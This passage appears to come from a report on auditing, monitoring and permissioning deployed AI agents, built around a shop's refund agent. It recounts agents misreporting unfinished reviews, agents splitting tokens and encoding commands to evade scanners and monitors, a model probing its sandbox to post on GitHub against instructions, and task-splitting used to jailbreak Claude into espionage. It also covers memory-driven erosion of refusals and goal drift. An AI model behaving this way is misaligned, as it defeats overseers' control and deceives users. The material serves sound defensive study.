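In the AISI incident, the Tor traffic set off an alarm, but staff had to review the traces to find the related actions. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the attack only from GitHub or the maintainer, or later from its own routine review.

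Audits can also miss silent failures, especially when an agent leaves something out. Transluce gives the example of an agent that says its code is ready when it never started the required reviews. No single step in the trace is suspicious, so the reviewer has to read the whole run to establish that something is missing. Similarly, Transluce decided not to measure laziness because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected something it could have done.

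### Tests, ordinary use and selected cases

Much of this evidence comes from tests whose conditions differ from normal use. In the live-internet incident, AISI had switched off filters that protect the public versions of the models, and a faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. A hacking test also rewards an agent for finding a way round obstacles. The rates from CAISI and UK AISI are therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant or a refund agent would cheat.

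This objection applies less to the Transluce sessions, because developers were using the agents for their own work. Severe cases of each kind of conduct still occurred in about 2% of the public sessions. But open-source developers who share their sessions may not be typical users, and roughly four in five of the public sessions used one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Rates were much lower among Transluce's own staff, so the public figures may not apply to other workplaces.

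In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool calls, and passed more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no run triggered an alert of the highest severity.

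The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as some they had not. Agents had disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of the model to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real example of sabotage or scheming. It described its models as too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal.

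At most about one run in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert, far below Transluce's rates. OpenAI and Transluce looked for different conduct and set different thresholds, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's agents behaved better. OpenAI's monitor may also have missed cases. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

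The selection of incidents is a more serious problem for METR's catalogue. METR took 18 of its 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Of these 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, an imbalance that may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

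The catalogue is therefore good evidence that certain types of failure exist, but it cannot show how common they are. The studies by CAISI, UK AISI and Transluce are better for estimating frequency because each applied the same review to a whole set of runs, though their counts still depend on the reviewer's judgement. For example, Transluce describes an agent that repeatedly overrode a project's protections while its user kept asking for more changes. The user may not have minded, and a reviewer cannot tell from the trace whether the agent went too far.

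## Misuse and drift that appear only across many runs

A reviewer with the right background information could have recognised most of this misconduct in the trace of a single run. But a reviewer would have to combine traces from multiple runs to find the online shop's pattern of 40 small refunds or its climbing refund rate.

### Grouping by account, topic or method

The misuse a reviewer finds depends on how they group the runs. Grouping the shop's conversations by account would miss the person with many accounts. Grouping by topic would collect all the complaints about broken vases, including the honest ones. Grouping by method might work better, for example by looking for claims that share a bank card, a turn of phrase or an unusual delay between delivery and complaint.

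Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of criminals who stole data and demanded ransoms. The groups used different tools and seemed unconnected, but Anthropic compared their approaches and aims and concluded that they belonged to the same operation.

Comparing accounts can also change what a reviewer looks for. Anthropic summarised each of the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then looked for patterns. It concluded that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated their attacks, and no longer in technical skill. The sample included only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so the conclusion may not hold for those it missed.

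### Reading upwards from summaries

Nobody can read and compare millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses language models to group conversations with Claude by subject, so staff can study how people use the model without reading the conversations.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from systems like Clio, describes Clio's several layers of privacy protection. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few conversations or few users. Another model then rates each group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

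Discarding small groups protects people with unusual requests, but it can hide rare misuse. If the shop discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it would lose a group made up of the 40 refund claims.

Anthropic developed a different method for monitoring computer use, a feature released in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025) that a classifier giving each interaction a single score loses the information needed to tell the two apart.

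The method first summarises each interaction. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), and the summary reduces it to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world effects and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request to a model, which writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across one user's interactions.

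The report describes the kinds of use, assigns any harm to a tier and cites representative interactions. A staff member reads it and, if it seems to show a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is needed because the model chose the citations, which may not be typical.

The model also has instructions to flag plainly harmful use that is missing from its list of harms. Sumers and colleagues report that it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. This is some evidence that the method can discover new kinds of misuse, though it is only one example and a fairly obvious harm.

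Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. They found the reports on users harder to evaluate. Checking the interactions behind a report of suspicious behaviour can expose a false alarm, but it reveals little about harmful users whose reports showed nothing suspicious.

### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

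A summary of what the user wanted can also repeat the user's cover story. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the attacks into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents had no information about the wider purpose.

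Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign, in mid-September 2025, because the attack was sustained, but does not specify which signal it used. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as they went. They found about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

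A legitimate security firm might also set off an alarm for sustained activity, so investigators had to piece the separate tasks back together to establish that they formed one campaign. They also had to check Claude's results, because it had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data.

Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes illicit distillation across far more accounts. In illicit distillation, a company secretly collects the outputs of another company's model to train its own. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account, which a busy business customer could plausibly send.

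Anthropic looks for such campaigns in account metadata and irregular activity, which can reveal networks of accounts that resell access. It then tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts individually, because traffic can move to other accounts after a ban. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and the traffic quickly moved to another pool. The attribution warrants some caution, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds most of the evidence. Anthropic also says the cases in the report are its most notable ones and not typical misuse.

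Sometimes the evidence needed to recognise misuse is outside the provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, among other cases. In one operation, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), a single ChatGPT account generated a batch of comments and six accounts on X posted matching text. A reviewer would have needed the posts on X to see that one writer was posing as several people, because the ChatGPT records alone showed only someone drafting comments.

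A provider may also have traces of only part of the operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) noted that OpenAI was increasingly finding actors who seemed to use several AI models. An audit of one provider's traces may therefore find a few harmless-looking pieces and miss the rest.

### Measuring drift

A reviewer can measure drift by comparing how often an agent does something easy to count, such as granting a refund, in two periods when its permissions were the same.

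An overall rate can mislead, however. The share of the shop's conversations that end in a refund during period t is

r(t) = Σ w(c, t) × p(c, t),

where c is a type of request, w is the share of conversations of that type and p is the probability that the agent grants a refund for it. The rate can rise because p has risen, which means that the agent treats similar requests more generously. It can also rise because w has changed and customers now bring different requests.

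Suppose the agent grants refunds in 10% of conversations about damage and 2.5% of all others. If one conversation in five is about damage, the overall rate is 4%. A badly packed batch of vases then raises that share to one in three, and the overall rate becomes 5%. The agent uses its refund permission more often, but it treats each request as it did before.

New users and new data can therefore change the rate by changing the work the agent is given. Model updates, edited instructions and accumulated memory can change how the agent does the same work. An audit has to separate these causes because they have different remedies. The shop might need better packaging if the work has changed, or an older version of the model if an update has changed how the agent does it.

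### Model updates

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard test results had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

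The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version. It believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, a gradual change that took months to explain. One goblin metaphor is harmless, so someone reading a single answer would have had no reason to object. OpenAI began investigating after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

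OpenAI traced the cause by breaking the total down by type of use. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in other answers. OpenAI then found that a training reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training before OpenAI found the cause.

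The goblins did no evident harm, but the case is useful because the investigators started with a vague complaint, counted the occurrences, and found a concentrated source and a probable mechanism. A reviewer could investigate invented damage reports the same way.

### Edited instructions and settings

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16, it added an instruction to write less.

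Because each change affected different users at different times, together the changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own use of the product and its tests did not initially reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests.

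The instruction to write less also went through weeks of internal testing without a visible problem. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests while removing individual lines from the instructions. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. These were declines in quality, not harmful acts, but a change in how often an agent skips an identity check could go unnoticed for the same reasons.

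An agent's behaviour can also stay the same after an operator edits its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had agents run a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit, then rewrote the original instruction to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

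### Accumulated memory

Some agents store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them for later ones. This links otherwise separate runs and can change an agent's behaviour without any action by the operator.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent very like the shop's. Its memory contains past cases in which refunds earned good feedback, so it begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for them. The team wrote 40 test cases about sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business.

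The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows that a misleading memory can steer an agent, not how often agents develop one. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Each test had only 10 questions, so one answer could change the measured rate by 10 percentage points.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary software tasks. With these strategies in its memory, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

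Memories of harmless work can have this effect even if they contain no bad advice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories from only harmless tasks and then tested them with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five of these models carried out. In the control condition, the models received additional instructions of the same length instead of the memories.

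| Model | Without memory | With memory | Same length, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control is good evidence that the content of the memories, rather than the longer prompt, caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues examined memories that had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most explained how to carry out a task, and the researchers concluded that these encouraged the agent to act instead of declining. The rate of harmful responses rose early and did not return to its starting level in any model. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

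An agent's memory can also mix good and bad lessons. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents on such mixtures across seven domains and 36 types of risk. In one example, an agent stores a user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches and later treats it as sound advice.

An agent's goal can also change over a long history. In a study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, four models managed a simulated fund while messages from colleagues and the press pressured them to pursue a different goal. Each setting used 20 randomised runs. All four drifted to some degree, though a more forceful instruction reduced the drift considerably.

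Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and 10 randomised runs. They scored drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B,

where A is the money invested in line with the goal, M is the money invested against it and B is the total budget. An agent with 75% of its budget in line with the goal and 25% against it scores 0.25. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero for 30 steps.

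The researchers also had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across settings. In an emergency room simulation, the effect depended heavily on the setting, so the drift in the fund may not be the same size in other work. For the shop, the risk is that a new model picks up its predecessor's habits when it continues the predecessor's conversations.

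### A rise from 4% to 5%

The shop notices that 4% of conversations ended in a refund before the model update and 5% afterwards. It should check whether chance could explain the difference before looking for a cause.

With a significance level of 5%, the test will report a change in only 5% of cases when the true rate has stayed the same. With a power of 80%, it will detect a real rise from 4% to 5% in 80% of cases. The number of conversations needed in each period is approximately

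n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For the shop,

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700.

To detect the rise reliably, a shop with 300 conversations a day would need about three weeks of data from before the update and three from after. By then it would have granted about 67 additional refunds, worth up to $6,700. With 1,000 conversations in each period, it would detect the rise only about one time in five. Larger changes need much less data, and about 550 conversations in each period are enough to detect a rise from 4% to 8%.

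The shop can count refunds in its payment records without reading any traces. To find out whether invented damage reports had become more common, it would first have to classify the conversations, and errors in that classification could hide a change or create a false one.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If all 40 refunds to the person with many accounts fell in the second period, they would add 0.6 percentage points to that period's rate, and one customer's fraud would account for more than half of the apparent drift. A reviewer should look for linked accounts before attributing the drift to the model.

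Searching for unexpected changes can also produce false alarms. If the shop compares 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even when nothing has changed. The shop can still search widely, but it should test any difference it finds on conversations it did not use in the search.

### From a change to a harm

Even a statistically reliable rise does not show that anything is wrong. The updated agent may be inventing damage, or it may be granting valid claims that the old version wrongly refused. And an agent that has invented damage reports at the same rate since its first day shows no drift.

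To tell whether a change in refunds comes from the agent or its customers, the shop can compare refund rates within each type of request. It can also replay stored conversations with the old and new versions of the agent, using a simulated refund tool. If the new version grants more refunds in response to the same messages, the difference is not due to a different mix of customers. A replay doesn't show how customers would have responded to different answers, so it works best for decisions that depend on what the customer has already written.

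Someone then has to judge whether the refunds were justified. A reviewer could check 100 random refunds from each period, in mixed order and with the dates hidden, against the customer's messages, the shop's policy and any returned parcel. Hiding the dates keeps the reviewer from judging the later refunds more harshly.

Suppose the agent granted 268 refunds before the update and 335 after it, and a reviewer checks a sample of 100 from each period. If the reviewer finds 5 unjustified refunds in each sample, the agent is granting more refunds but is no less accurate. If the reviewer finds 5 in the first sample and 20 in the second, unjustified refunds have risen from about 13 to 67, which accounts for most of the increase. The payment records are the same in both cases.

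### Rate limits and alarms

Software could arguably do much of this work. A rate limit can cap the refunds per bank card, and an alarm can go off when the weekly refund rate leaves its normal range. Both would work faster than an audit. The espionage campaign supports this view, since its sustained activity triggered detection before investigators knew what it was.

The objection is right once someone knows what to count. OpenAI could easily have set an alarm for the word "goblin", but nobody had a reason to until people noticed the word in the answers.

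General alarms, such as those on the number of requests, can catch some problems that nobody specifically suspected. They are weakest when the total looks normal, as it would if an agent began to refuse valid claims and grant false ones in equal numbers. Reviewers should therefore leave routine counting to alarms and rate limits, and look for quantities that nobody counts yet.

### The privacy cost

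The other objection is harder to answer. To recognise the person with many accounts, the shop has to link conversations that both that person and every honest customer may have thought were separate. The combined record can reveal more than any one conversation does, including when a customer was ill, moved house or ran short of money.

Summaries reduce this problem but do not remove it. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries of computer use as to the original text, which implies it considers both equally sensitive.

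Investigations can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that some of the companies it accuses of distillation had passed their own customers' requests to Claude. The traffic contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom probably did not know that their requests had reached Anthropic. Anthropic's published report describes some of these people's work without naming them.

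The shop could limit the intrusion by replacing each card number with the same code every time it appears. A reviewer could then find a card with 40 refunds without learning whose it was, and a different employee could look up the owner if there was a reason to. The protection is incomplete because customers often give their names and addresses in the conversation. Sharing the codes with other shops would expose more fraud, but would also make it possible to track honest customers across shops.

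Measuring drift requires much less personal data. To compare refund rates before and after an update, the shop needs the date, the model version, the type of request and the outcome, and it can delete the customer's identity. It needs to link accounts only to check whether a few people caused a rise in the rate.

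## Turning an audit finding into a new permission

The shop's audit has traced 40 small refunds, paid through many accounts, to one household. The shop can close the accounts and try to recover the money, but its agent would still pay the next person who tried the same thing. To prevent that, the shop has to work out why the agent paid, choose a fix, test it on past conversations, roll it out gradually and check whether the abuse has stopped.

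### Establishing the cause

Finding the step where a run went wrong is hard. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of the failed runs in the Who&When dataset. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested on such runs for CatchBench identified it in about half of them.

Shah and Kathrotia put part of the blame on ordinary logs, which contain prompts and tool calls. Many failures begin when the software around the model moves information, for example when it shortens a long conversation or saves something to memory. In one set of tests they cite, methods for shortening conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. A reviewer with an ordinary log might conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction, when in fact the shortened conversation had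 left it out.

Shah and Kathrotia's remedy is to log each of these transfers, including where each piece of information came from, what a summary kept, and who approved an action and when. They tested this on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults. With logs of tool calls alone, they identified the exact step that caused the fault in 16.7% of the faulty runs. With the full records they did so in 98.3%, but this fell to 48.3% when they removed the information about sources. The full records would probably be less effective in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the six kinds of fault themselves and designed the records to expose such faults.

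The right fix depends on what caused the behaviour. The refund agent's invented damage reports could come from a summary that dropped the instruction to quote the customer, from a stored memory that people like getting refunds, or from the updated model itself. The shop can test each explanation by rerunning the same conversation with only that element changed. The 40 refunds have a simpler cause. The agent had no information in any run about earlier refunds to the same household.

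### Choosing a remedy

| What the audit finds | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent opens orders of customers it is not serving | A narrower permission that covers only the current customer's orders |
| One household collects refund after refund | A cumulative cap |
| Some unusual refunds are valid and others are not, and no simple rule separates them | An approval step |
| Test credentials open the live payment system | A repaired environment, with credentials that work only on the test system |
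| The refund rate climbs after a model update | A standing monitor that alerts staff to the next rise |
| The agent invents damage in many kinds of conversation | Retraining, or a different model |

An operator often needs several of these. Retraining takes longest, and a shop that rents its model from another company may only be able to switch models. In the meantime, the shop could require approval for every damage claim.

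The easiest response is to add a line to the agent's instructions, but that does not create a limit. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to rule on a series of commands. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous ones, and one model treated "please execute this" as approval.

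Because the agent had no count of earlier refunds, the shop is considering a cap of three refunds per household in any 30 days. The payment software would keep the count, so the cap would work whatever the agent wrote.

### Replaying the cap on past conversations

An operator replays a rule by applying it to stored traces in their original order and recording which actions it would have stopped. Because the agent does not run again, replay takes little compute and tests every version of the rule on the same actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses replay to compare policies for agents that manage computer systems.

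The shop tests the cap on 50,000 past conversations, including the 40 abusive ones. The cap stops 38 of the 40. The other two get through because the household had received only one earlier refund that month, a legitimate one, so the cap allowed two more. But the cap also stops 120 legitimate refunds, some to families who had bought several items from a faulty batch and others to students who shared an address.

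Of the 158 conversations the cap stops, only 38, or 24%, are abusive. The other 120 are honest, though they are only 0.24% of all honest conversations. If the cap refused these refunds outright, it would save the shop at most $3,800 and deny honest customers up to $12,000. The shop should therefore hold the refunds for an employee's approval. At 300 conversations a day, the 50,000 cover about five and a half months, so the employee would check about one refund a day.

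The replay has to count only the refunds that the cap would have allowed. Suppose a strict cap of three refunds in 30 days, and a household that received refunds on days 1, 10, 20, 25 and 35. The cap would have blocked the refund on day 25, leaving only two in the 30 days before day 35, so the last refund would have gone through. A replay that counted the day 25 refund as paid would wrongly block the last one too.

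### When the traces lack the necessary facts

To replay the cap, the shop needs the time and household of each refund, and confirmation that the payment went through. Public collections of agent traces often lack such details. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five general rules to three of these collections. Each rule flags a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion, unless someone approved it earlier in the run. On runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails and other data, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be between 22% and 38%.

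Most of these false alarms came from gaps in the traces. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and then leaves the agent to work, so nobody can approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, as a list of keywords would have done. None of the three collections recorded actual times, so nobody could have replayed a 30-day cap on them. In tau-bench, where users can answer the agent, 52.5% of the traces contain a user's permission before the agent makes a change.

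A narrower rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. This cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could still hide 94% of the flagged transfers by planting one line of text that looked like an account record. Accepting only payees from lookups that the agent had really made closed this gap. The shop should similarly take the household from its order system, not from an address the customer types into the chat.

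Replay software can also contain errors. In the same study, the search term "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched the names of tools for the chat service Slack. After the researchers corrected this and one other error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. The shop can look for such errors by checking a few dozen refunds by hand, including some that the replay stopped and some that it let through.

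Even a correct replay doesn't predict how people or agents will respond to a new rule. The person with many accounts might give up after the first held refund, or use a different address.

### Introducing the rule in stages

The shop can first test the cap without enforcing it. For a few weeks, the payment software logs which refunds it would have held but pays them as before, so a programming error won't delay anyone's refund. The shop can then enforce the cap for a small share of households and extend it to everyone if the delays are short and the employee's decisions seem sound.

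An approval has to apply to one specific action. Jing built a system that checks an agent's commands before they run, then attacked it. In the first version, an approval covered only the description of an action, so the agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A later version, which let the agent reuse approvals, blocked only 77.8% of such attempts, but it blocked all of them once each approval expired after one use. At the shop, an approval should specify the order, the amount and the recipient, and it should expire after one payment. Otherwise the agent could use an approval for a $20 refund to pay out $100.

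Jing found four defects of this kind by running tests and none by reviewing the design. One of them made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall figures. In the final version, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.8% before Jing added a sandbox, but the system wrongly denied 11.1% of harmless tasks. An operator who counted only the blocked attacks would have missed these denials.

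The employee who approves refunds needs more information than the agent had. If the screen shows only the amount and the complaint, one of the 40 refunds will look as reasonable to the employee as it did to the agent. The screen should also show the household's other refunds. Three in four held refunds will be valid, so the employee may get used to clicking "approve". Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also says that people stop paying close attention.

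### Checking that the failure has not moved

The cap will reduce the number of refunds per household whether or not the abuse has stopped, because that is the number it restricts. The shop needs a measure that the cap doesn't control, such as refunds per bank card or the share of "broken" goods that come back intact. If refunds per card rise while refunds per household fall, the person may be using neighbours' addresses. The shop should also keep reviewing a random sample of the refunds the cap lets through.

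Agents can get around a limit too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on one task for very long periods. The model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined when it ran. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

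In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so changing the model's permissions afterwards could not undo the disclosure.

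OpenAI paused the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then reran the model in a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less often.

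Unlike the shop's replay, this test let the model respond to the new safeguards. But OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct, so a run without problems could be due to chance. OpenAI also gives no counts, and its severity ratings are debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

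On July 20, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had begun to restore access. The same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from a hacking test, not this internal use, so it doesn't contradict the report. But it does show that success in one setting proves little about a company's other agents.

### Deriving permissions from logs

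An operator can also use records of ordinary activity to decide what to permit. Hospitals faced this question before AI agents did. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient record system. Staff could override the normal access rules by giving a reason, as they might need to in an emergency. They did this so often that Røstad and Edsberg did not regard the overrides as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative. But the informative reasons showed what access staff regularly needed, which could be used to write ordinary rules that replace some of the overrides.

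The shop could use its approvals in the same way. If the employee writes "faulty batch of vases" instead of "OK" and that reason recurs, the shop can exempt the batch from the cap.

Policy mining derives access rules from logs automatically. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) presented an algorithm that generalises individual accesses into rules about kinds of users and data. The difficulty is deciding how far to generalise. A log of ten nurses reading records on their own wards fits the rule that nurses may read records on their own ward, but also the rule that nurses may read any record. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) found that existing methods produced rules that were too permissive when the log covered only a fraction of the possible requests.

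*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. The system records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an incoming email. A classifier compares the call with past runs and allows it, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. For uncertain calls, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients, come from a trusted source or appeared in earlier harmless runs. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

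Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs when the researchers tested its rules on the same traces they had used to build them. When they built the rules from one set of tasks and tested them on another, the system still blocked more than 90% of attacks but allowed only 64% to 79% of harmless runs, depending on the version. For the shopping agent, which is the most similar to the refund agent, it allowed between 5 and 8 of 11 harmless runs. A real shop would have far more than 11 runs to learn from, but it would also get requests that its logs did not contain.

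Anthropic's permission classifier for Claude Code is less directly connected to past failures. In auto mode, the classifier, a language model, decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It works from written instructions, including more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents went further than users wanted, and it uses examples adapted from this log to explain what the classifier should block. It does not say that it trained the classifier on the log.

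Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier let 17% of them through, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic had used the same cases to tune part of the system. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

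Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, in several kinds of test, auto mode matched or outperformed developers clicking through approval requests. Anthropic had earlier warned that auto mode's classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Rules fitted to the last incident

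One person was responsible for all 40 abusive refunds, so the shop has tested the cap on a single case. The cap stopped 38 of them, but that doesn't show it would catch 95% of abuse in general. Someone who used ten addresses could collect 30 refunds a month without needing approval. The lists of forbidden commands that Rashidi describes are similarly easy to get around.

A better test uses incidents that were not used to write the rule, such as older fraud cases or later ones. If the shop has none, it should treat the cap as untested against other people's methods. It should also retest the cap after changing the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a fixed set of rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others, because only some models kept failing in the same few ways.

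The shop could write a broader rule, such as one that counts refunds across accounts that share an address, bank card or phone number. This would be harder to evade, but it would hold more honest refunds, and a replay could estimate how many. Each new rule also adds false alarms. Ten rules that each held 120 different honest refunds would hold 1,200 in all, so the shop should review old rules regularly and drop those that no longer catch anything.

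### Past misuse treated as normal use

If the shop had set its cap before the audit, using the highest number of refunds any household had received in a month, the cap would have been 41. The log showed one household receiving the 40 abusive refunds and one honest one in the same month.

Agent-Sentry could make the same mistake. Sequeira and colleagues count a run as harmless if nobody had planted instructions in the data the agent could read, and they assume the user is honest. By this definition, all 40 abusive conversations are harmless, and the system would learn to permit more of them. The definition suits their goal of stopping outsiders from hijacking an agent, but not a shop whose customers may be the attackers.

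Permissions granted for convenience can become normal in the same way. Many Claude Code users had permanently allowed broad groups of commands to avoid approval requests. If these permissions had still applied in auto mode, the classifier would never have checked the most dangerous commands, so Anthropic suspends the broadest permissions while auto mode is on.

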